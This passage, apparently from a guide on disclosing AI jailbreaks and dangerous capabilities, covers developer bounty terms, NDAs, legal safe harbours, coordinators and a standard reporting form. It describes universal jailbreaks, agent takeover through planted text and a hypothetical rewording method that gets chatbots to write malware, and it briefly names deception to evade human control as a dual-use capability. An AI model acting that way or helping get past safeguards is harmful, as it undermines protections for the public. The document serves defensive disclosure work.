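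Lewis and colleagues argue that the danger of a piece of information depends on who might use it. Only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person can exploit a hole in a bank's software. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they probably know an easily discovered fact already, or soon will, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing the same fact may give many of them a step they could never have managed on their own.

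### What a lone discoverer cannot see

Judging a finding in this way requires knowing what defences exist, who else has found the same thing and what is holding attackers back, and people working alone seldom know any of these.

A case from biology shows that even experts can misjudge a danger when they don't know which defences work. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They and the journal agreed not to publish its genetic sequence because they believed no treatment existed. Without the sequence, few laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. According to Lewis and colleagues, too much caution can get in the way of assessing a risk.

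It is also hard for a discoverer to see what other people have reported, and AI has made such reports much more common. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in April, the developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, two different people reported the same bug, which had never happened before. Each might reasonably have thought they were the only one who knew about it, but the people reading the list could see both reports.

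Attackers' bottlenecks are the hardest of the three to judge. A weapon may require several pieces of information, and Lewis and colleagues argue that the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous one to release. In biology, that piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. If so, a chatbot that can work out why an experiment keeps failing may help an attacker much more than one that recites a published protocol. A discoverer without laboratory experience could easily find the recited protocol more alarming. Information can also substitute for something an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment, so judging how much a finding would help attackers requires knowing what they lack.

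These blind spots can make a finding look more or less dangerous than it is. The botulinum researchers erred by withholding too much, so they needed someone to check their result rather than advice to be more secretive.

### When deference does harm

The same arithmetic also counts against giving too many people a veto. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him. He stayed there because one giantess refused. In the table's row for unanimous agreement, five well-meaning people who can each veto a useful warning block it 57.8% of the time, exactly as often as at least one of five people acting independently would publish a harmful one. A reporting process that requires approval from the developer, its lawyers, a government agency and an outside evaluator would create the reverse of the curse,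 in which one mistaken veto blocks a useful warning.

People can disagree for years about what counts as a useful warning. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox let the virus kill vaccinated mice. Critics feared that somebody would do the same to smallpox and said the work should not have been published. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another laboratory might add such a gene to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it had shown that a vaccine might not be enough. The warning would probably not have come out if publication had required everyone's consent.

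Deference also fails when the people deferred to would benefit from silence. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US position in the Vietnam War was. Most of his colleagues with clearance to read them presumably thought a leak would be wrong, so a vote among those able to leak would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit that this result is uncomfortable. Their 2013 version adds that the people most likely to favour the leak, such as the American public, could not make it. They propose widening the vote to include outsiders.

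Outsiders can't judge a dangerous finding without seeing it, and whether to show it to them is what's in dispute. The 2013 paper also raises this difficulty and suggests imagining how they would vote if they knew. But a discoverer is likely to assume that others would agree with them. A more practical approach is to ask people who will keep the details confidential and don't answer to anyone the finding would embarrass. Such people are hard to find because developers have products to sell, governments may want to keep quiet about a broken cipher so they can exploit it, and some evaluators depend on developers for access. Bostrom's 2011 paper warns more generally that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

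*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, raises a broader objection. Its examples of people who did great good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who championed handwashing in hospitals against the opinion of other doctors. The post argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that a principle telling them to conform more will slow progress. It argues that opponents of an action should instead have to identify the specific harm it would do.

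Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have had bad results if people had always followed it. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than those who did damage, and that strong pressures to conform may have held people back too much in the past, so that the curse moved the world towards a better balance. But the objection still holds wherever those pressures are still strong, as they may be for an employee considering exposing an employer.

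The objection is weaker for hazardous technical details. The post makes a partial exception for weapons technology because everyone understands its harm and altruists seldom release it. But Allan Brooks meant well when he wrote to strangers about what he thought was a way to break the world's encryption.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument for the curse but thinks that institutions usually catch the mistakes of overoptimistic individuals. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials will follow, most of them designed to find such problems. The curse matters most where society lacks this protection, as with rare but extreme disasters, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. Armstrong put future AI in all three groups. By the same reasoning, a researcher can post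 that a chatbot is rude without consulting specialists, but should consult them before deciding what to do with a working recipe for a toxin, because nobody could stop it after it was posted.

### If attackers will find it anyway

The case for waiting also weakens if attackers are about to make the same discovery. In an April 2026 mailing-list discussion, one participant argued that maintainers should treat any vulnerability found with a language model as already public, since anyone who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) reported that different groups were sending in the same bug within the few days it took to merge a fix.

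A flaw can go unnoticed for years and then be found twice within months. This happened with EDK II, the open-source code beneath most server firmware, which is the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), the mistake dates from April 2008. Google's AI system flagged it in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September. An attacker with a good enough model might have found it too. But publishing the flaw at once would have left defenders with little to install. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that even a finished fix could take months to reach the machines that need it.

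iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports a related point by the developer Greg Dahlman. He argues that AI has made finding bugs much cheaper but has not made fixing them cheaper or faster to the same degree, and that dropping embargoes would not close that gap.

The risk of rediscovery does limit how long a delay is worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 2% chance each day of making the same finding. The chance that they make it is about 6% over three days spent consulting a specialist, and 84% over 90 days. Publishing on the first day gives it to all of them immediately. Rediscovery is therefore a strong reason not to stay silent for long, but a weak reason to skip a short consultation. The same applies to jailbreaks, where many people are trying similar tricks on the same models. If a finding took rare expertise or equipment,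 the daily chance may be far lower and a longer wait easier to justify.

### Consulting before publishing

Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, calls the reporting of vulnerabilities a classic example of the unilateralist's curse. The paper discusses software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Millett says that someone who finds a way past the screening should not announce it before there is a fix, which may never come, but should report it to those who need to know, such as the makers of the software, policymakers and biosecurity professionals.

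Lewis and colleagues suggest choosing the form of disclosure that gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. A discoverer could send the full details to the people who can build a defence, warn users in general terms and tell them what to switch off, and keep the working method out of anything public. In the botulinum toxin case, the discoverers could have shared the sequence with verified laboratories without putting it in a public database. A discoverer working alone can draw up such a plan, but needs other people's knowledge to judge which details would help defenders and which would help attackers.

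Most findings will turn out to need little of this caution. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of sharing information are usually so large. A specialist can often tell the discoverer within a day that a hazard can be ignored, and the discoverer can then publish with more confidence.

Asking for advice does not commit the discoverer to permanent silence. If the first body consulted has an interest in keeping the finding quiet, or never answers, the discoverer can go to another with different interests. If both oppose publication, that is much better evidence against publishing than opposition from two people who share an employer. When both have seen the evidence and given reasons, a discoverer who still wants to publish should ask what the others would have to know for their caution to be right, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

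## Reporting to the developer: programmes, secrecy terms and legal protection

Someone who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards should normally report it to the developer first. The developer can block a jailbreak on its own servers, look for other users who have tried it and suspend their accounts. A coordinator or government body would have to pass the report on to the developer for any of this to happen.

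Some findings should go to someone other than the AI developer, such as a security flaw that an AI system has found in somebody else's software. If a shop's chatbot runs on a rented model and leaks customers' orders, the shop probably has to fix it. A discoverer should also look for another recipient if the finding is that the developer has concealed a danger, or if the developer will accept the report only under a contract that forbids telling anyone else.

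### Where each developer takes reports

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes, which deal with software faults such as a bug that lets one user access another's account. They differ in what they offer people who find a jailbreak.

Anthropic has the most reporting routes, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical faults in the company's websites and systems, and excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty rules on the platform HackerOne have the same scope. Almost anyone can report under either, apart from people under US sanctions. Anthropic also invites emails about jailbreaks in both documents, but the 2025 policy lists a mailbox called usersafety and the 2026 rules list one called modelbugbounty. A cautious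 discoverer could email both a description that leaves out the working jailbreak text, and ask for a secure way to send it.

Anthropic has two dedicated routes for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. In January 2026, its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a form for them and mentioned no application or NDA. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new one, but applicants must be accepted and sign an NDA. Participants get free access to the latest model and try to make it answer a set of harmful biological questions.

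Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it pays nothing but accepts submissions from anyone, without an NDA. Someone with a finding in a later model should ask whether the programme covers that model.

OpenAI runs three bounties, the first of which is for security faults. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the new rates OpenAI set in November. A critical fault in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base payment of $30,000, or $100,000 if it is exceptional.

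OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems specific to AI, such as an attacker planting text that takes over somebody else's agent. The takeover must work at least half the time, which excludes a trick that works one time in ten, even though an attacker can keep trying. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a definite remedy.

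The remaining bounty is for universal biological jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) made it a permanent private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000, which is half the base payment for an exceptional software fault. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI directed people reporting other jailbreaks to a feedback form.

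Google launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, the bounty excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems, though Google encourages people to report these too. For such reports, Google relies on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". Users get no receipt and have nowhere to explain a method, so they can only complain about a particular answer. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, and Google warns that it may not act on submissions. The button could at least send the model's version, but neither tool suits a universal jailbreak.

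Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that Meta also excluded jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, and that they found no other way to report them to the company. SpaceXAI's bounty rules directed people to report problems with its models to a safety mailbox. Barton-Cooper had used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

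### What the secrecy terms forbid

Sending an email or pressing a feedback button requires no NDA, but it leaves the publication date unsettled. The formal programmes have stricter terms. In this table, the terms for OpenAI's security bounty date from July 2024, and those for its biological bounty come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and apply to the round that opened in April.

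| Programme | NDA | Publication | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | None mentioned | After Anthropic confirms in writing | Allowed |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Required | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Allowed |
| OpenAI, security | None mentioned | After OpenAI authorises it | Not mentioned |
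| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Required | NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages | No exception mentioned |

Even the milder terms leave the developer in control of when findings are published. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them to stay silent until it confirms in writing, and sets itself no deadline for doing so. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI set a target of 90 days but did not promise to meet it. Under CERT/CC's 2000 policy, by contrast, a vendor that did nothing for 45 days could expect publication anyway.

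Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most to the two biological bounties. They accept that an NDA guards against publishing a working jailbreak too early. But these NDAs never expire, so even years later the discoverer cannot reveal that the jailbreak existed. Software companies have started attaching similar NDAs to their bounties, and security researchers dislike them. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

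An NDA can also prevent a discoverer from warning other companies. If a universal jailbreak works on both Claude and ChatGPT, a participant who submits it to Anthropic's biological bounty can't then send it to OpenAI without Anthropic's consent, and ChatGPT may stay vulnerable. Reporting to both companies before joining either bounty might avoid the problem, but some NDAs may also cover earlier findings. A discoverer who has already signed can ask the developer to pass the finding on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement.

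Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can take jailbreak reports without an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic, which needed to show that it had a credible process after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over its cyber skills. The subject may also explain part of the difference, since a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced it. That justifies keeping the recipe secret, but it is a poor reason to hide that a safeguard failed and that the developer has repaired it.

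Developers sometimes loosen secrecy terms. Partners in Project Glasswing, who use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for software vulnerabilities, at first had to keep their findings inside the project. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic began letting them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed the usual standards of responsible disclosure.

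The developer also decides how serious a report is. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to set payments in its biological bounty, at its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models held up against outside testers, which gives them a reason to rate a successful attack as less serious. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers and has personal contacts at others. Even so, developers dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish its rubric and let an independent expert hear appeals. So far, Anthropic has published a severity scale only for cyber jailbreaks, and that scale is a draft.

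### The developers' side

Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in the field they want to change. Barton-Cooper finds and reports jailbreaks, and FAR.AI could gain work if developers relied more on outside specialists. Their description of the terms mostly matches the companies' own pages, but they go too far in claiming that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had its public form for biological jailbreaks in January, and its bounty rules list an email address for jailbreaks of any kind.

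Their account of developers' motives is harder to check. They suggest that developers may ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. SpaceXAI may have stayed silent for this reason, or because nobody reads the mailbox.

Developers have good reasons for some of their caution. If a jailbreak leaks before it is fixed, anyone who sees it can use it to collect dangerous answers, which they will still have after the fix. Reports also take time to read. In October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software, which had paid up to $31,337 for the most serious faults. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, and that Google plans to redesign the programme and give an update in early 2027. Three weeks after the suspension,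 OpenAI, by contrast, raised its rewards and added a bonus for high-quality reports.

Both programmes deal with software faults, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. A jailbreak is often quicker to reproduce, since staff can enter the prompt and read the answer. But judging whether a biological answer is correct takes an expert, and few companies could spare one to check every alarming screenshot. The biological bounties reduce this work by fixing the questions in advance.

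Google's objection that jailbreaks need long-term work, which OpenAI also raised in its 2024 bounty rules, is mostly an argument against paying for each report. A company doing that work on its safeguards still needs to hear about a universal jailbreak, and it could monitor a mailbox and acknowledge reports without promising a quick fix. Paying also has advantages. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that somebody might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

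### Legal risk

Testing a safeguard usually breaks the developer's usage policy, because the tester has to ask for something harmful. The most likely penalty is a ban. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A ban can also block the tester's access to the conversations that prove the finding, so it helps to keep notes outside the account.

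Terms of service may forbid more than harmful requests. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel give the examples of "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", and warn that a broad reading of such terms can deter researchers. Someone who uses a script to run one prompt 200 times, to measure how often it works, could arguably be collecting data automatically.

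Computer-misuse law is a more serious risk, but probably a less likely one. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and a company can also sue under it. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, published by the news site CyberScoop, quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that the policy had helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

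A researcher who checks whether an attacker could make an agent leak its user's emails is clearly studying security. It is less clear whether the term covers someone who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen. The policy also does not stop the developer from suing or another country from prosecuting.

### What a safe harbour covers

A full safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue, report or ban a researcher who tests in good faith and within the developer's rules. Actual promises are often narrower. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy "in our sole determination", but makes no promise about the researcher's account. The policy also excludes adversarial testing of models, so it is unclear whether the promise protects people who look for jailbreaks, even though Anthropic asks them to report what they find.

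OpenAI's 2024 rules were clearer on this point because they extended the safe harbour to research on model issues, even though jailbreaks earned no reward. The software hosting site GitHub offers a fuller safe harbour to people who test its own systems. It promises not to report accidental or good-faith violations to the police, and gives researchers a limited exemption from its site policies. It may share the substance of a report with another affected company, but only after that company has committed not to sue the researcher.

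A developer can waive only its own right to take legal action. A safe harbour from Anthropic doesn't bind prosecutors, a rival whose model the researcher also tested, or the owner of a website that an agent damaged during the test. It also doesn't make it lawful to keep illegal images. Researchers lose the protection if they demand money for their silence.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a broader plan: standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers, disclosure programmes with a wide scope and a safe harbour, and a shared system that passes reports to everyone affected. Its 34 authors include lawyers and security specialists as well as AI researchers. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel propose that developers take no legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules. Anthropic's wording,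 by contrast, protects researchers only if Anthropic decides that they acted in good faith. Longpre and Appel also want people to be able to report anonymously and stay in touch while the developer reproduces the flaw, and they note that an ordinary email address is poorly suited to this.

In February 2025, shortly before that plan appeared, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. The most direct response since then has been the standard safe harbour for AI research that HackerOne (2026) launched in January. It covers attempts to get past safeguards as well as tests of a model's general behaviour. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue the researcher, and to support them if somebody else does.

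HackerOne also recommends that protection apply by default, that a company not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that it never withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's "sole determination" clause conflicts with the second recommendation. Adopting the AI safe harbour is optional and doesn't change what a programme covers, so a company can display the badge and still refuse to reward jailbreaks. The AI safe harbour field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's rules from May 2026, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had adopted the safe harbour.

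State legislators have not provided the missing legal protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills from seven US states, four of which are now law in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the bills has a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses a frontier model, though they also create no new offences for researchers. The bills mostly require large developers to plan for catastrophes, which in many of the bills include cyberattacks. Disclose.io infers that developers may respond by refusing more requests from legitimate security researchers.

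Connecticut's law comes closest to helping, because its definition of a cyberattack covers only unauthorised access. The analysis covers people who use a model to test something else, such as a company's network. People who test a model's own safeguards still depend mainly on the developer's promises.

### What to ask before signing

The words "responsible disclosure" on a programme's page reveal little about its terms. Bugcrowd's *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor*, a guide from another bounty platform, distinguishes three kinds of policy. Under "coordinated disclosure", researchers may share details once the owner has fixed the problem and given permission. Under "discretionary disclosure", they may share details only after requesting and receiving explicit permission. Under "non-disclosure", they may not share anything, or even mention that a private programme exists.

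Before signing, a discoverer should get written answers to these questions:

- Does the agreement cover what I found before I joined, or only what I find through the programme?
- May I tell other developers whose models have the same weakness, a government body, or my own lawyer?
- When may I publish if you never fix the problem?
- After a fix, may I reveal that the jailbreak existed and how serious it was, if I leave out the prompt?
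- If you reject my report, am I still bound to silence, and can anyone independent review your decision?
- Does your safe harbour apply to jailbreak research, does it rule out account bans as well as lawsuits, and can you withdraw it later?
- What may you do with my submission? (In its biological bounty, Anthropic reserves the right to use, share and publish submitted data indefinitely.)

If the answers are unsatisfactory, the discoverer can propose the narrower NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend. It would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let the discoverer describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. It would also allow disclosure to governments and other affected developers. A company may well refuse to change its contract for one applicant. The discoverer can then use a public form or mailbox, but would give up a possible reward of up to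 $35,000 from Anthropic or $50,000 from OpenAI.

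## Reporting to coordinators, governments and incident databases

A report to the developer is enough if one company owns the problem, reads its mail and can repair what it sells. In four situations the discoverer needs to tell someone else as well:

- Several developers have the same weakness. Each has to make its own repair, and the discoverer may not know who they all are.
- The developer doesn't respond. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to a report about a chemical weapon. A coordinator may know someone inside the company and can tell them that the report deserves attention.
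- The model's weights are public. The developer can't repair copies already downloaded, but companies that run the model for customers can add filters of their own, and a hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, which at least slows their spread.
- The danger concerns national security, for example because a model gives real help with nerve agents. Officials can warn hospitals or restrict the sale of ingredients, and no AI company can do either.

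In most of these cases, whoever reports the finding should still tell the developer before the other recipients, or on the same day. The main exception is a finding that the developer is hiding a danger.

### Twelve places to report, and why people miss them

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). Three belong to security organisations: CERT/CC, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The other five are three public databases, a bounty platform and a reporting scheme run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD scheme has no public submission form.

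Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's security form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Nine offer some route to publication. Eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre's team found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors.

The forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's. A longer form doesn't always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's 7 fields cover 11 kinds, while the AI Incident Database's 19 fields cover 9.

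Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and four from coordinating bodies. From the survey and these conversations, they identified five problems:

1. People can't find the right place. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE.
2. It is hard to tell what each place accepts. Google describes four kinds of prompt attack, for example, but its bounty covers only three. The databases also sort harms into different categories, so an entry in one doesn't translate easily into another.
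3. Forms leave out details that developers need. Most have a field for the model's name but none for its version or for how the user reached it.
4. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so the discoverer types the same facts into one form after another. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they need to know this to decide what is urgent.
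5. Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal to possess. Google's bounty programme directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

The fourth problem takes up the most time. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

The survey is already becoming outdated, because the team looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks.

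### What each recipient does with a report

CERT/CC takes reports about any company's products. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how reports about AI are handled. Experts from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into their own products. They can assign a CVE number, a standard label that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability, and publish a note about the vulnerability.

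In April 2025, the coordinator CERT/CC published a note about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But CERT/CC can't force anyone to fix a problem. Its main leverage is the prospect of publication, which suits jailbreaks better than findings that are more dangerous to publish, such as a recipe for a toxin.

CISA helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure. The CISA form in the survey is for organisations that have suffered a security incident, and it has at least 18 required fields. MeriTalk's *CISA Debuts New Vulnerability Reporting Form* describes another form, for vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. CISA also takes reports by email, and it adds confirmed cases to a public catalogue with advice on how to fix them. It is a good contact for someone who learns that criminals are exploiting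 a flaw in hospital software, but is poorly suited to reports of a chatbot explaining how to make a poison.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that gathers reports of harm, mainly from the news media, so that researchers can look for patterns across companies. It does not fix problems or manage embargoes, so a discoverer should file a report only when the harm is already public or the embargo is over.

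Mozilla's 0DIN, the bounty platform in the survey, specialises in AI flaws. It takes reports about any company's system and coordinates with the affected vendors, so it is another option for reporting a jailbreak that works on several models.

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement is between its member companies, so outsiders can't report to the Forum under it. They can only tell one member and ask it to inform the others. Developers outside the Forum, including many of the companies that release their models' weights, will not hear about the problem this way.

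### The FLARE-AI form

FLARE-AI is meant to replace these separate forms with one report that works everywhere. Its form has eight steps. Six fields are required, and reporters with more to say can fill in up to 30.

The first step consists of three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody with bad intent could use it. The answers sort reports into four types:

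| | Harm has happened | No harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could use it maliciously | Security incident | Vulnerability |
| No malicious use | Real-world incident | Hazard |

The later questions depend on the type, so a person reporting bad medical advice from a chatbot doesn't have to answer questions about attackers. The form asks about the system, the harm, the evidence and any plans to publish. It also shows the developer's usage policies so that the reporter can say which one the model may have broken. Contact details are optional.

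In the last step, the reporter downloads the report in a machine-readable format and chooses who should get it. The form suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers: the developer of any model named, CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, and incident databases for harm that has already happened. FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report by default.

Many details of the form came from the consultation. Reporters wanted it short, while recipients wanted enough information to act on. Someone objected that the label "policy violations" sounded like a confession by the reporter, so it became "potential policy violations". Academics pointed out that a chatbot's flattery or subtle misinformation might look minor for each user but still be serious for society, so the form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

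The version of the form that Zhu and colleagues released on 1 July 2026 was a demonstration. The paper describes automatic delivery to any of dozens of organisations, but only a few had agreed to receive reports directly. Carnegie Mellon University says one of these connections is to VINCE, CERT/CC's case-management system. For the other organisations, the form produces a file and a list of recipients, and the reporter has to send the file. Reporters should count a report as delivered only when the recipient confirms it.

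There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research. So far they have only tried early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found.

In 2025 Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to route AI flaw reports to everyone affected. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* mentioned talks with partners about a pilot. FLARE-AI now supplies the form and some of the routing. Even with every connection working, human coordinators such as those at CERT/CC still have to negotiate the embargo, because software can't decide when three competing companies should publish.

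### One report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher finds a way to reword requests so that chatbots help write malicious software. In new conversations with a mild test request, the method works 14 times out of 20 on company A's model, 9 out of 20 on company B's, and 17 out of 20 on company C's model, which anyone can download.

On FLARE-AI's form, the researcher answers that the flaw has caused no harm yet, that somebody could use it maliciously, and that it doesn't involve child abuse material. These answers make the submission a vulnerability report. The researcher gives a contact address because it would be hard to get the details from an anonymous reporter. The researcher then lists the three models, with their versions, settings and success rates, and says whether the tests ran through a website or a programming interface.

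In the description, the researcher writes that rewording a forbidden request in a certain way gets all three models to comply, but leaves out the wording. Under steps to reproduce, they write that the prompt is available through an encrypted channel, and attach one screenshot with everything but the first line of the answer blacked out. In the section on publication, they say they intend to publish and suggest a date.

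The form then suggests recipients. The researcher keeps the three developers and CERT/CC, and leaves out any public database until the embargo ends. Because delivery may fail, the researcher also downloads the file and sends it to each developer's own channel for jailbreaks, telling each one that the others are getting it too. The researcher submits a fourth copy through CERT/CC's own form and asks CERT/CC to find other companies that might be affected, including those that run company C's model for customers.

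Companies A and B reply and receive the prompt. The researcher already has a case open with CERT/CC, so if company C never replies, CERT/CC can approach it and the firms hosting its model. CERT/CC can also ask A and B not to publish details while C's model is still exposed.

Keeping the prompt out of the general report matters because any recipient could leak it. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is about 6% with three recipients and 22% with twelve. FLARE-AI's design would send the full technical details to developers and only the public part to incident databases, but it is safest not to enter the prompt at all.

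### Reporting a capability instead of a defect

A researcher may find a dangerous capability in a model rather than a fault, and the people who most need to know about it may not work in AI. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a reporting system for such findings after interviewing 66 experts. They took their definition of dual-use capabilities from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It covers high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as making weapons of mass destruction much easier for non-experts to build, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, or evading human control through deception.

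The proposal has three roles. A finder identifies the capability, and could be the developer, a contractor testing the model, a government tester or an unaffiliated researcher. A coordinator, ideally inside the US government, collects reports, sorts them and passes on the important ones. Defenders are those who can reduce the harm. Depending on the danger, they might be the agency that protects power stations, a cloud company that could refuse to run the model, or the firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

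Reporting a dangerous AI capability differs from reporting a software defect in several ways. The AI developer may discover the problem itself, whereas a software developer normally learns of a defect from someone else. Most of the repairs happen outside the model, in hospitals, power grids or DNA laboratories. The capability may also be useful for defence, so removing it isn't always the aim.

A software embargo normally ends with a patch, whereas this embargo is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers can use the capability. O'Brien and colleagues say the plan can work only if attackers don't yet know the capability exists or can't get access to a model that has it.

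They illustrate the process with a fictional case. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find and patch weaknesses in one sector after another. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and finds few weaknesses left to exploit.

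Anthropic's Project Glasswing has since done part of this without a government coordinator. But the US government estimated that the freely downloadable DeepSeek V4 Pro was only about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, so the story's timetable now looks generous.

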